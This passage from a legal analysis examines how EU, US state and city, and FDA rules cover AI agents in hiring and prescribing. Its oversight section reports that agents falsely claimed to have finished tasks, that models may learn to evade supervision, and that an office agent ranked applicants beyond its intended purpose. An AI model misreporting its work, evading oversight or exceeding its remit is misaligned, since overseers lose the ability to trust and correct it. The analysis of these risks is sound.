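- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
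- it performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

This is assistive wording inside an autonomy-neutral law, but it has the opposite effect from the assistive definitions in American statutes. It describes the software that escapes the heavier duties, so a system is less likely to escape the more it does by itself. (The EU's data protection rule on solely automated decisions works the other way, because human involvement can take a decision outside it.)

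The draft guidelines leave the provider of the broadly advertised office agent little room to rely on the fourth condition by arguing that the hiring manager chose whom to invite and the agent only prepared the choice. According to the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, and a provider cannot get an exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A human reviewer's role is relevant only as evidence of how limited the system's own task is.

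Several of the agent's tasks that Thursday would be exempt if a separate program did them. The Commission's examples of exempt software include programs that organise CVs in a searchable database, send acknowledgements and schedule interviews. But the Commission classifies a matching tool that lists the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The hiring manager who read 12 of the 140 files relied on the agent's scores at least as heavily.

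Scoring applicants probably also counts as profiling, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as likely performance at work. A system on the Annex III list that profiles people can never use the exemption.

A provider might respond by splitting the agent into modules and claiming the exemption for each harmless one. The Commission anticipates this and would assess the combined system, including "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A later paragraph in the draft appears to deny the exemption to any system that forms part of an agentic one, whatever the purpose. It cites in support an earlier paragraph about natural persons, which has nothing to do with agents, so the cross-reference is evidently a mistake. The narrower version makes more sense, because the later paragraph, read literally, would make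 an agent that only schedules interviews high-risk while exempting a simpler program that does the same job.

The exemption, and the profiling rule that limits it, apply only to systems whose intended purpose is already listed in Annex III, so neither affects the carefully restricted office agent.

### Oversight of work nobody asked for

*Article 14* requires providers of high-risk agents to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Because this duty follows from high-risk status, a system that operates without human involvement can still fall under the Act.

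Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each step an agent takes. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the kind of oversight required depends on the provider's risk assessment, with a stricter rule for biometric identification. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough when someone can still reverse them. When an agent sends messages to outsiders or makes payments, the provider may need to add confirmation prompts, ways to undo an action, or limits that the customer can adjust.

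The paper's greater concern is whether oversight will work at all. A language model's training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision, and later training may have rewarded the model for evading it. Telling the agent to accept supervision is therefore not enough, and the controls have to be outside the model. Similarly, the Act's recital on oversight, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints as *Recital 73*, calls where appropriate for built-in constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself".

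External controls help only if they are in the right place. A confirmation prompt on outgoing mail would have shown the office manager 140 polite acknowledgements and nothing about scores. A log would have recorded the agent opening attachments and saving a document, which it would also have done if it were only filing applications. The agent's own account may not help either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites tests by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. It also cites a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing. This could easily happen to the hiring manager, who had no reason to open the other 128 files.

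Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not require a provider that properly excluded recruitment to build the oversight that might have revealed the ranking. Yet an agent is most likely to surprise its users in this way when its provider did not expect it to do high-risk work.

### Whether the Act suits agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that the Act's existing framework "already addresses in principle" the risks that agents amplify. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of what the agent can do to the outside world, what data it handles, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. But it concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements.

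Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more sceptical in *Regulating AI Agents*. They stress that the EU adopted the Act before agents were widely used, and think it faces "significant obstacles" in dealing with them. In a report quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, The Future Society predicted that the standards European bodies are drafting would probably not deal fully with the risks of agents. Both criticisms are compatible with the Commission's view that the definitions cover agents.

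The furniture company's case supports the sceptics on classification. An inventory would have listed the office agent's abilities to read attachments, compare documents and write files. Each looks harmless alone, but the agent combined them into a high-risk use. There is still a reason to make an inventory, since a good one might have prompted the provider to ask whose documents would be in the inbox, but it could not have covered every combination.

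The Commission can add new uses to Annex III without new legislation, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the list. This power is useful when a harmful use is missing from the list, but it would not have helped the 128 applicants whose files nobody opened, because recruitment is already listed.

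## Automated decisions about people: software that assists a human and software that replaces one

Laws on automated decisions protect people whom software sorts, such as applicants for a job, a flat or a loan. Many of these laws apply only if the software has enough influence over the outcome, so their reach depends on what a human does with its output. New York City covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment. Colorado's new act covers output that serves to "make, guide, or assist" a decision, while California's privacy regulations cover only technology that wholly or substantially replaces the human decision-maker. An agent that rejects applicants on its own falls under all three, although the New York and Colorado wording requires some interpretation. The three laws differ more in their results if the company has a person click "approve" on the agent's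 decisions.

Suppose a hotel chain needs front-desk staff in New York, Denver and Sacramento. It gives an agent access to its recruitment inbox and calendar, and a manager types "Find 15 people to interview in each city." The agent reads 2,045 applications, scores each out of 100, invites the top 15 in each city and emails a rejection to the other 2,000 people. Nobody at the chain sees a score before the emails go out.

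### New York City's reading of "substantially assist"

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score or a recommendation. The law applies when an employer uses this output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The employer must get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city before using the tool on them.

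The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of the men who apply and 40% of the women, the "impact ratio" for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool without violating that law.

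Like California's inventory clause, the statute covers both assisting and replacing and so looks autonomy-neutral, but "substantially" leaves open how much help counts. The city's enforcement agency settled the point in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which gives the whole phrase a closed meaning. A tool is covered only if the employer does one of three things:

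- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that someone reached from other factors.

Under this rule, the law does not cover a score that counts for 30% of a hiring decision if an interview counts for 40%, but it does cover the same score if the remaining 70% is split among seven criteria worth 10% each. In ordinary English, the score is substantial help in both cases.

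The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that the department's first draft was narrower than the statute. Data & Society made the same objection in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The objection is fair, because the council wrote "assist" as an alternative to "replace", while the rule covers assistance only where the tool dominates every other consideration. After two rounds of comments, the department widened its technical definition of machine learning but kept the limits on "substantially assist".

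The hotel's agent meets the first condition because the chain relies solely on its scores. The department also describes a similar tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews. The employer needs an audit for that tool even though it is used only early in the process and does not make the final hiring decision.

The chain might still raise two objections to the wording. The first is that an agent that writes emails and books meetings produces much more than a "simplified output". But the agent also marks each applicant as invited or rejected, which is a classification under the rule. The second is that the rule covers techniques in which a computer at least partly sets the inputs and their weights "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". The developer trained the language model to predict text, and nobody tuned it to predict who would make a good receptionist.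 A court would probably reject this objection, because training that improves a model's handling of text also improves its sorting of CVs, and the argument would exempt the most capable screening software on the market.

### What employers did about the law

Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance in *Null Compliance* (2024). Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

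The other 373 employers, where the students found no audit, did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool at all, and others may have posted the audit on a page the students missed. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell graduates, so it is a better guide to professional jobs than to jobs such as hotel reception.

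An employer may also have concluded that its tool was outside the rule. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers as part of the study, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Twenty-six replies are too few to generalise from, and some of the 23 were surely right, but nobody outside the companies can tell which. Two employers can run the same model and have different duties because one gives the score more weight, and only the employer knows the weight. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

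Employers also have a reason to decide that they are outside the law, because a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

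Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) got similar results from a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because some tracking software doesn't score applicants and some of those companies may not hire in New York. The published audits were also weak evidence. Many lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools could often fail the four-fifths rule if the figures included the missing people.

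The city could have asked employers for the facts but checked very little. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations when they examined the same 32. The auditors also called the city's 311 line with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

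The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including one to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This could reduce null compliance, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the recruiter relies on a score. The department has also become more aggressive generally. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

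When Wright and colleagues wrote their study, they knew of no vendor whose product fully replaced human discretion in hiring, so the legal question was how much a tool assisted the person deciding. That question is easier to answer for an unattended agent, because its owner cannot argue that another criterion counted for more than the agent's output. But the owner can still keep the agent's use quiet, and a rejected applicant has no way of knowing that no person saw the application.

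### Colorado: output used to "make, guide, or assist"

Colorado's first AI act, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, repeals and replaces those provisions. It drops the duty of care and relies on notices, correction of data and human review. The new act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027.

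The act regulates automated decision-making technology, or ADMT. To count as ADMT, a technology must process personal data and generate output, such as a score or ranking, "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. These three verbs cover everything from full automation to modest help, so the definition in effect applies regardless of how autonomous the technology is. However, the act's duties apply only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or limiting the choices.

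"Make" seems to fit the hotel's agent, but elsewhere the act treats output as separate from the decision. Under the act, people use output in making a decision, and it influences that decision as one factor. Nobody at the hotel uses the scores, so the chain could argue that its agent does not influence the decision to reject someone because the agent's output is that decision.

This argument is ingenious but probably wrong. The act does not specify who must use the output, and the program around the model uses each score when it sends an invitation or a rejection. The score is still a factor even if it is the only one. The definition of a consequential decision also includes an "action made about a consumer", and the act expressly counts job applicants as consumers, so the rejection email qualifies even if software cannot decide anything. The section on developers refers to technology that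 customers use "to make consequential decisions". The official summary, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), likewise refers to a covered ADMT "making a consequential decision", although a summary is not law.

The consequences of the hotel's interpretation also count against it. The act gives people a right to human review after an adverse decision. If the act covered software that makes recommendations but not software that rejects applicants automatically, applicants whose files no human had opened would be the only ones without that right.

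Coverage under Colorado's act depends on how a company uses the software, regardless of what the developer intended. The furniture company's office agent, which ranked job applicants although its provider had excluded recruitment, was probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act. Colorado's act would cover the company's use of the agent, because the hiring manager chose interviewees from its shortlist. The developer would not have to supply documentation for that use unless it had marketed, configured or licensed the agent for such decisions.

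### Summaries and chatbots

Colorado's definition of ADMT has a list of exclusions, and vendors of agents will be interested in the ones for summarising and conversation.

A tool is not ADMT if an individual uses it "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The hotel's agent does most of these things in reaching a rejection, but it does not do "solely" these things, because it then sends the rejection itself. It also presents nothing for anyone to review.

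A less obvious case is an agent that gives the manager 2,045 short summaries with the best candidates at the top. Its vendor might call this organising information. A separate exclusion, attached to the definition of a consequential decision, exempts summarising for human review only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The exclusion for tools lacks this condition. A court would probably read the two together, because the definition of ADMT lists rankings as a kind of output and sorting by merit would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the act.

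Even an unsorted summary can keep someone from getting a job. Suppose the agent condenses a three-page CV into four lines and leaves out the applicant's six years at a rival hotel. It has treated those years as irrelevant, and the manager never learns of them. It is uncertain whether this is an "inference" under the act, and the answer will affect a great deal of ordinary office software.

The conversational exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in everyday language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content. It applies only if no person has marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a consequential decision, and an acceptable use policy prohibits that use. This protects the maker of a general chatbot when a landlord privately asks it about a tenant, but it does not suit software built to carry out tasks. Even if it covered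 the agent, the hotel chain would lose the exclusion once the manager told the agent to choose interviewees, because the intention of any "person" counts, including the customer's.

### Colorado's duties and the rules still to come

The chain would have to post a notice before using its agent in Denver. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to tell them in plain language what it decided and what part the agent played. The applicant could then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

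The act requires the reviewer in this "meaningful human review" to have authority to change the decision and training for the task. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence that is available, and know the output's intended use, its limitations and the main factors behind it. The reviewer may not "default to the system output". But the applicant gets the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a chain that had automated its screening to save labour might well argue that reconsidering hundreds of rejections by hand was not commercially reasonable.

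Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions, and until 2030 must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation if correction is possible. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature appropriated $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The attorney general must also adopt rules on the explanations and on human review by 1 January 2027, when the duties begin. Public comment and at least one hearing must come first. Rules on "materially influence" are optional and under the act could include presumptions and examples. A presumption that software materially influences any decision it carries out unattended would defeat the hotel's argument about "make".

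### California: only software that replaces the decision-maker

California also regulates ADMT, but there the term means technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a reviewer must:

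- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The 2023 drafts from the regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, were much broader and covered technology that would "facilitate" human decision-making. The November 2024 version, released for formal comment, covered technology that would execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. Substantially facilitating meant that the output was a key factor in a person's decision, and the agency's example was a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor. In May 2025 the agency deleted both executing and facilitating, which left assistive software outside the regulations.

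*FSOR Appendix B*, which collects the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to public comments, is the best guide to how the agency interprets the remaining words of the definition. One business commenter complained that the definition could cover "emerging agentic AI systems" that automate routine functions. The agency replied that a business using such tools as ADMT to make a significant decision about someone has the same duties as any other, and it offered no exemption. California's definition therefore clearly covers the hotel's unattended agent. Deleting "execute a decision" didn't change this, because software that executes a decision with nobody involved also replaces the decision-maker.

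The agency also deleted its definition of AI. One commenter feared that companies would now describe their algorithms as AI and claim to be exempt. The agency answered that ADMT includes any technology that replaces human decision-making, with or without AI. Its exclusion for calculators, spreadsheets and databases does not apply when one of them replaces human decision-making. Colorado, by contrast, excludes calculators and databases outright.

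From 1 January 2027, the hotel chain must notify applicants in Sacramento before using the agent and, if they ask, explain how it reached its decision. It must also let them opt out, unless it qualifies for an exception, such as offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The regulations also require a risk assessment. These requirements apply only when no qualified reviewer is involved.

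### Two hundred rejections an hour

Suppose the chain puts a human in the loop by changing the software so that an assistant in the personnel office must approve every rejection. The assistant sees the applicant's name, the score and a two-line reason, and can open the CV with a click. The assistant reviews all 2,000 rejections in ten hours, or one every 18 seconds, and overrules the agent four times.

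| Law | No reviewer | 200 an hour | Reviewer who studies every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Covered | Covered if the score outweighs every other criterion | Covered only if the score still does |
| Colorado | Very probably covered | Covered | Covered if the score still affects outcomes |
| California | Covered | Probably covered | Not covered |

In New York, the assistant's speed matters only as evidence of whether the chain is relying on the agent's output alone. It is if the assistant looks only at the score and the agent's reason for it. The chain could write a policy that lists five equally weighted criteria and claim that the assistant applies them all. Nobody could properly apply five criteria in 18 seconds, but an inspector would have to watch the assistant work to find out that the policy wasn't being followed.

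Adding the assistant strengthens the case for coverage in Colorado, because the score now guides a person's decision and the chain can no longer argue that output and decision are the same thing. The quality of the review matters later, when a rejected applicant asks for reconsideration. The assistant's original click would not satisfy that request, because someone who rarely opens a CV has not considered the primary evidence.

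In California, whether the regulations apply at all depends on the reviewer. The assistant may know what the score means and have the authority to ignore it, but must also analyse the output and other relevant information. Several commenters had warned the agency about this kind of reviewer. They argued that people rely too heavily on automated systems, and that businesses would add minimal human involvement to avoid the rules, as the commenters believed employers had done under Local Law 144. They wanted the agency to cover assistive systems again, or at least to require that reviewers have enough time and resources.

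The California Privacy Protection Agency refused, saying its text already did this. It replied that a reviewer who must analyse the output must devote the necessary time to doing so, and that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage". On that reading the assistant does not meet the requirement, because 18 seconds is long enough to read a score and a reason but not to compare them with a CV. But the agency also assured business commenters that a reviewer need not examine "all" information, and it set no minimum time. If the chain slowed the assistant to 40 files an hour, or 90 seconds each, it could plausibly argue that its agent was no longer ADMT, even though the agent's scores might determine just as many outcomes.

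Four reversals in 2,000 could mean that the assistant defers to the agent or that nearly all of the agent's rejections were sound, so the count alone is inconclusive. Records of how often the assistant opened a CV, and for how long, would be more informative. The chain could also add some plainly wrong rejections to the queue, such as a candidate with ten years' experience and a score of 12, and count how many the assistant caught. California's definition of human involvement does not require such a test, but a business with a genuine reviewer would benefit from the results.

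California exempts decisions with human review because the agency regards decisions made without human involvement as riskier, and a company that pays for real review has reduced that risk. But the exemption also encourages companies to choose the cheapest review that qualifies. Colorado avoids that incentive by keeping assisted decisions within the law, but this means companies must give notices even when their staff read every file.

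### When a score is already a decision

European data protection law has the strictest wording in limiting its coverage to software that replaces a human, but a court has interpreted it to include some decisions in which software assists one. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result.

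The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Employing the assistant would therefore not be enough to exempt the hotel chain, even though the word "solely" in the article, taken literally, would exempt it.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It gave a lender negative information about a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked what the score was based on, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms and withheld the details as trade secrets. It maintained that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decisions.

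The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, if that result significantly affects the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The lender usually could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty under Article 22 to do so.

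If the hotel chain opened a branch in Hamburg, Article 22 of the GDPR could apply to the unattended agent without relying on *SCHUFA*, because the recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers. With the assistant in place, the judgment offers an additional argument that the agent's score may itself be the decision, since the assistant followed it 1,996 times out of 2,000.

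The hotel chain's case differs from SCHUFA's, where the scoring company and the lender were separate and the Court's ruling refers to a third party that receives the score. The hotel chain runs the agent itself, so an applicant can demand an explanation from the company that rejected them, which narrows the gap that concerned the Court. But the broad meaning of "decision" does not depend on how many companies take part, and it would be strange if a company could avoid Article 22 by doing both the scoring and the rejecting itself. It is harder to say how closely a person must follow a score before they draw "strongly" on it, and the Court did not give a figure. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each file and agrees with the agent 95% of the time might be deferring to it or reaching the same conclusions independently.

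American courts are not bound by the judgment, and in Colorado they would have little use for it, because the act already covers output that assists a decision. New York's test of whether a score outweighs every other criterion resembles "draws strongly", but Local Law 144 places its duties on employers and employment agencies, whereas *SCHUFA* reaches the company that calculates the score. (In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California has allowed job applicants to pursue a software vendor under discrimination law, on a different theory.)

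The reasoning in *SCHUFA* would change the law most in California, where it also fits the text worst. If a court held that a business decides "without human involvement" whenever its reviewer follows a score closely, it would restore the "key factor" test that the agency deleted in May 2025. The agency told commenters that its regulations were consistent with the EU's approach. They are consistent with the words of Article 22, but less so with the Court of Justice's reading of them. If a reviewer meets all three of California's requirements and still follows the score nearly every time, the state's regulations do not cover the software, but under *SCHUFA* the score could still be an automated decision.

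## Medical software that supports a clinician, and software that prescribes

US device law exempts some medical software because it supports a clinician. Software that acts without a clinician does not qualify for the exemption and faces more regulation. Prescribing law lets only licensed practitioners prescribe, and Utah has had to waive its own rules for companies that want their software to prescribe. An agent that prescribes may therefore need federal permission as a device and also lack the legal status of a prescriber.

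### The exemption for decision support

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Makers of many devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. In December 2016 Congress took some "clinical decision support" software out of the definition by adding section 520(o)(1)(E). The FDA explains the exemption in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, the maker must intend the software to:

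- work without acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor;
- display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- support a health care professional, or give one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
- enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

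The last two conditions use assistive wording to describe software that is exempt from regulation, as does the EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks. The condition on images does not depend on autonomy, since a program that measures a nodule on a scan is a device even if a radiologist checks every measurement.

Suppose a clinic uses a program for urinary infections. It reads a patient's symptoms, allergies and past antibiotics, compares them with a practice guideline, and shows the doctor three suitable drugs in order of preference, with reasons for each. The program is exempt if its maker also explains how it works and what data it uses.

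The vendor then changes the program to name only the best drug. The FDA considers output that names a specific treatment to be a directive, which the exemption does not cover. But the agency says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a professional to consider.

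Finally, the vendor lets the program send the prescription straight to the pharmacy. No professional now receives a recommendation or can review its basis, so the program fails both assistive conditions. The model and the drug are the same as before, but the program is now a device that the FDA has not said it will leave unregulated.

The vendor could not solve this by having another agent check the prescription. The FDA defines a health care professional as an "individual" whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified, and that word ordinarily means a human being in law. Software that advises patients directly also falls outside the exemption.

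Having a doctor approve the software's prescriptions might restore the exemption, even if the doctor approves them all without reading them. The exemption's conditions concern what the maker intends and supplies, whereas California's test of human involvement depends on what the reviewer actually does. The FDA does consider automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, and it excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the suggestion. But a urinary infection is not usually urgent in that sense, even if the doctor has many patients to see.

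### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance made no allowance for software that gave a single recommendation. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said the agency was imposing conditions that Congress had not written, according to the law firm Covington (2026). Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argued that the guidance had "inadvertently imposed a ceiling" on what AI tools could do, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

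The FDA issued its revision on 6 January 2026 and a minor correction on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unusual for the agency to make such substantial changes without seeking public comment. Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The change helps makers of software that advises clinicians, but it does little for an agent that acts alone, because a clinician must still receive the single recommendation. Gottlieb had also distinguished tools that add to a clinician's information from those that provide "autonomous diagnoses".

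### Devices that work without a clinician

A maker that loses the exemption can still sell its software if it satisfies the FDA. In April 2018 the agency authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without needing a clinician to interpret the pictures, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

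Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites for the trial, which they published in 2018. The software correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and about 90% of those without it. The exemption would not have required this direct evidence of how well the software performs its task. However, IDx-DR would have needed authorisation even if a specialist had checked every result, because it analyses medical images.

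A more recent device is closer to an agent. In June 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for software that uses a language model to talk to patients with type 2 diabetes between appointments. DHInsights (2026) describes it as an agent that can adjust medication doses and order laboratory tests. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, considers the clearance a workable model for other companies, but expects clinical AI to keep supporting clinicians, partly because state law restricts the practice of medicine.

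### "Augmented intelligence" and the billing codes

The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers to expand "AI" as "augmented intelligence", though its news writer Robeznieks notes in *CPT code set facilitates development of useful AI-powered devices* that people often call it artificial intelligence. The AMA's term defines AI as assistive, since it implies a clinician whose intelligence the software augments.

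The association also publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American doctors use to describe their services when they bill for them. An appendix sorts medical software by its output and the clinician's part in using it. The AMA revised the categories in May 2026, and *CPT Appendix S* now distinguishes:

| Category | What the software produces | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
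| Assistive | Relevant data, without a score or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or classification | Uses it in managing the patient |
| Autonomous, level I | A diagnosis or a specific recommendation | Accepts or rejects it |
| Autonomous, level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable chance to stop it first |
| Autonomous, level III | Treatment that starts automatically | Oversees performance and can intervene |

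"Autonomous" here means that the software reaches a conclusion by itself, whether or not it can act on that conclusion. The program that names one antibiotic for a doctor to consider could therefore be autonomous for billing, while the FDA treats it much like decision support. If the program sends prescriptions itself, it moves to level II or III, depending on whether the doctor gets a chance to cancel them.

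The revision also gave clinicians a larger role at level III. The earlier wording, in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, only required a clinician to take the initiative to contest what the software had started. The new text requires clinicians to oversee and review the software's performance. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the group behind the taxonomy, told the AMA that autonomous devices would still be "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

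In *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the AMA counts 43 codes that use the categories, up from one in 2021. But a billing category does not authorise software to treat anyone, and it has little influence on companies that charge patients directly, as those in Utah do.

### Utah's waiver

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. Because these laws specify who may prescribe, they exclude an AI agent whether or not they define AI.

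Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which temporarily relax state rules for a particular product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also take part. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

The most recent agreement concerns Magic Health, which trades as Nolla Health. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the company relief for 12 months under section 13-72-401 of the Utah Code, and only for the services in the company's proposal. Nolla must obey every federal, state and local law that the agreement does not expressly waive. It may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs.

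### Renewals, and then first prescriptions

Utah's first prescribing pilot began around the start of 2026 with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews existing prescriptions. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the patient to a doctor. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), about 190 drugs were eligible at the start, but painkillers, injectables and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder were not.

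The law firm Dinsmore reports in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that a physician must verify the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class before the software may renew that class by itself. After that, physicians check a random sample of about 10%. In July 2026, six months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every order, although the press had described the software as autonomous.

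In April, Utah approved a similar pilot by Legion Health for renewing psychiatric medication, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*.

Nolla's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because its software can issue a first prescription. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers only skin treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The patient answers questions and photographs their face from five angles, and the app calculates an "acne severity score". Within about 15 minutes, it produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

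In Becker's Hospital Review, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's details:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
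- After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the last one cannot begin before late December 2026. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

The agreement rate is a useful measure in the first stage, because two physicians judge each case independently. The target for adverse events is less informative. Even if none of 100 patients suffers a serious event, the true rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 500 patients, that limit falls to about 0.6%. This may be enough for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but it would be weak evidence of safety for a riskier drug.

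### A doctor or a device

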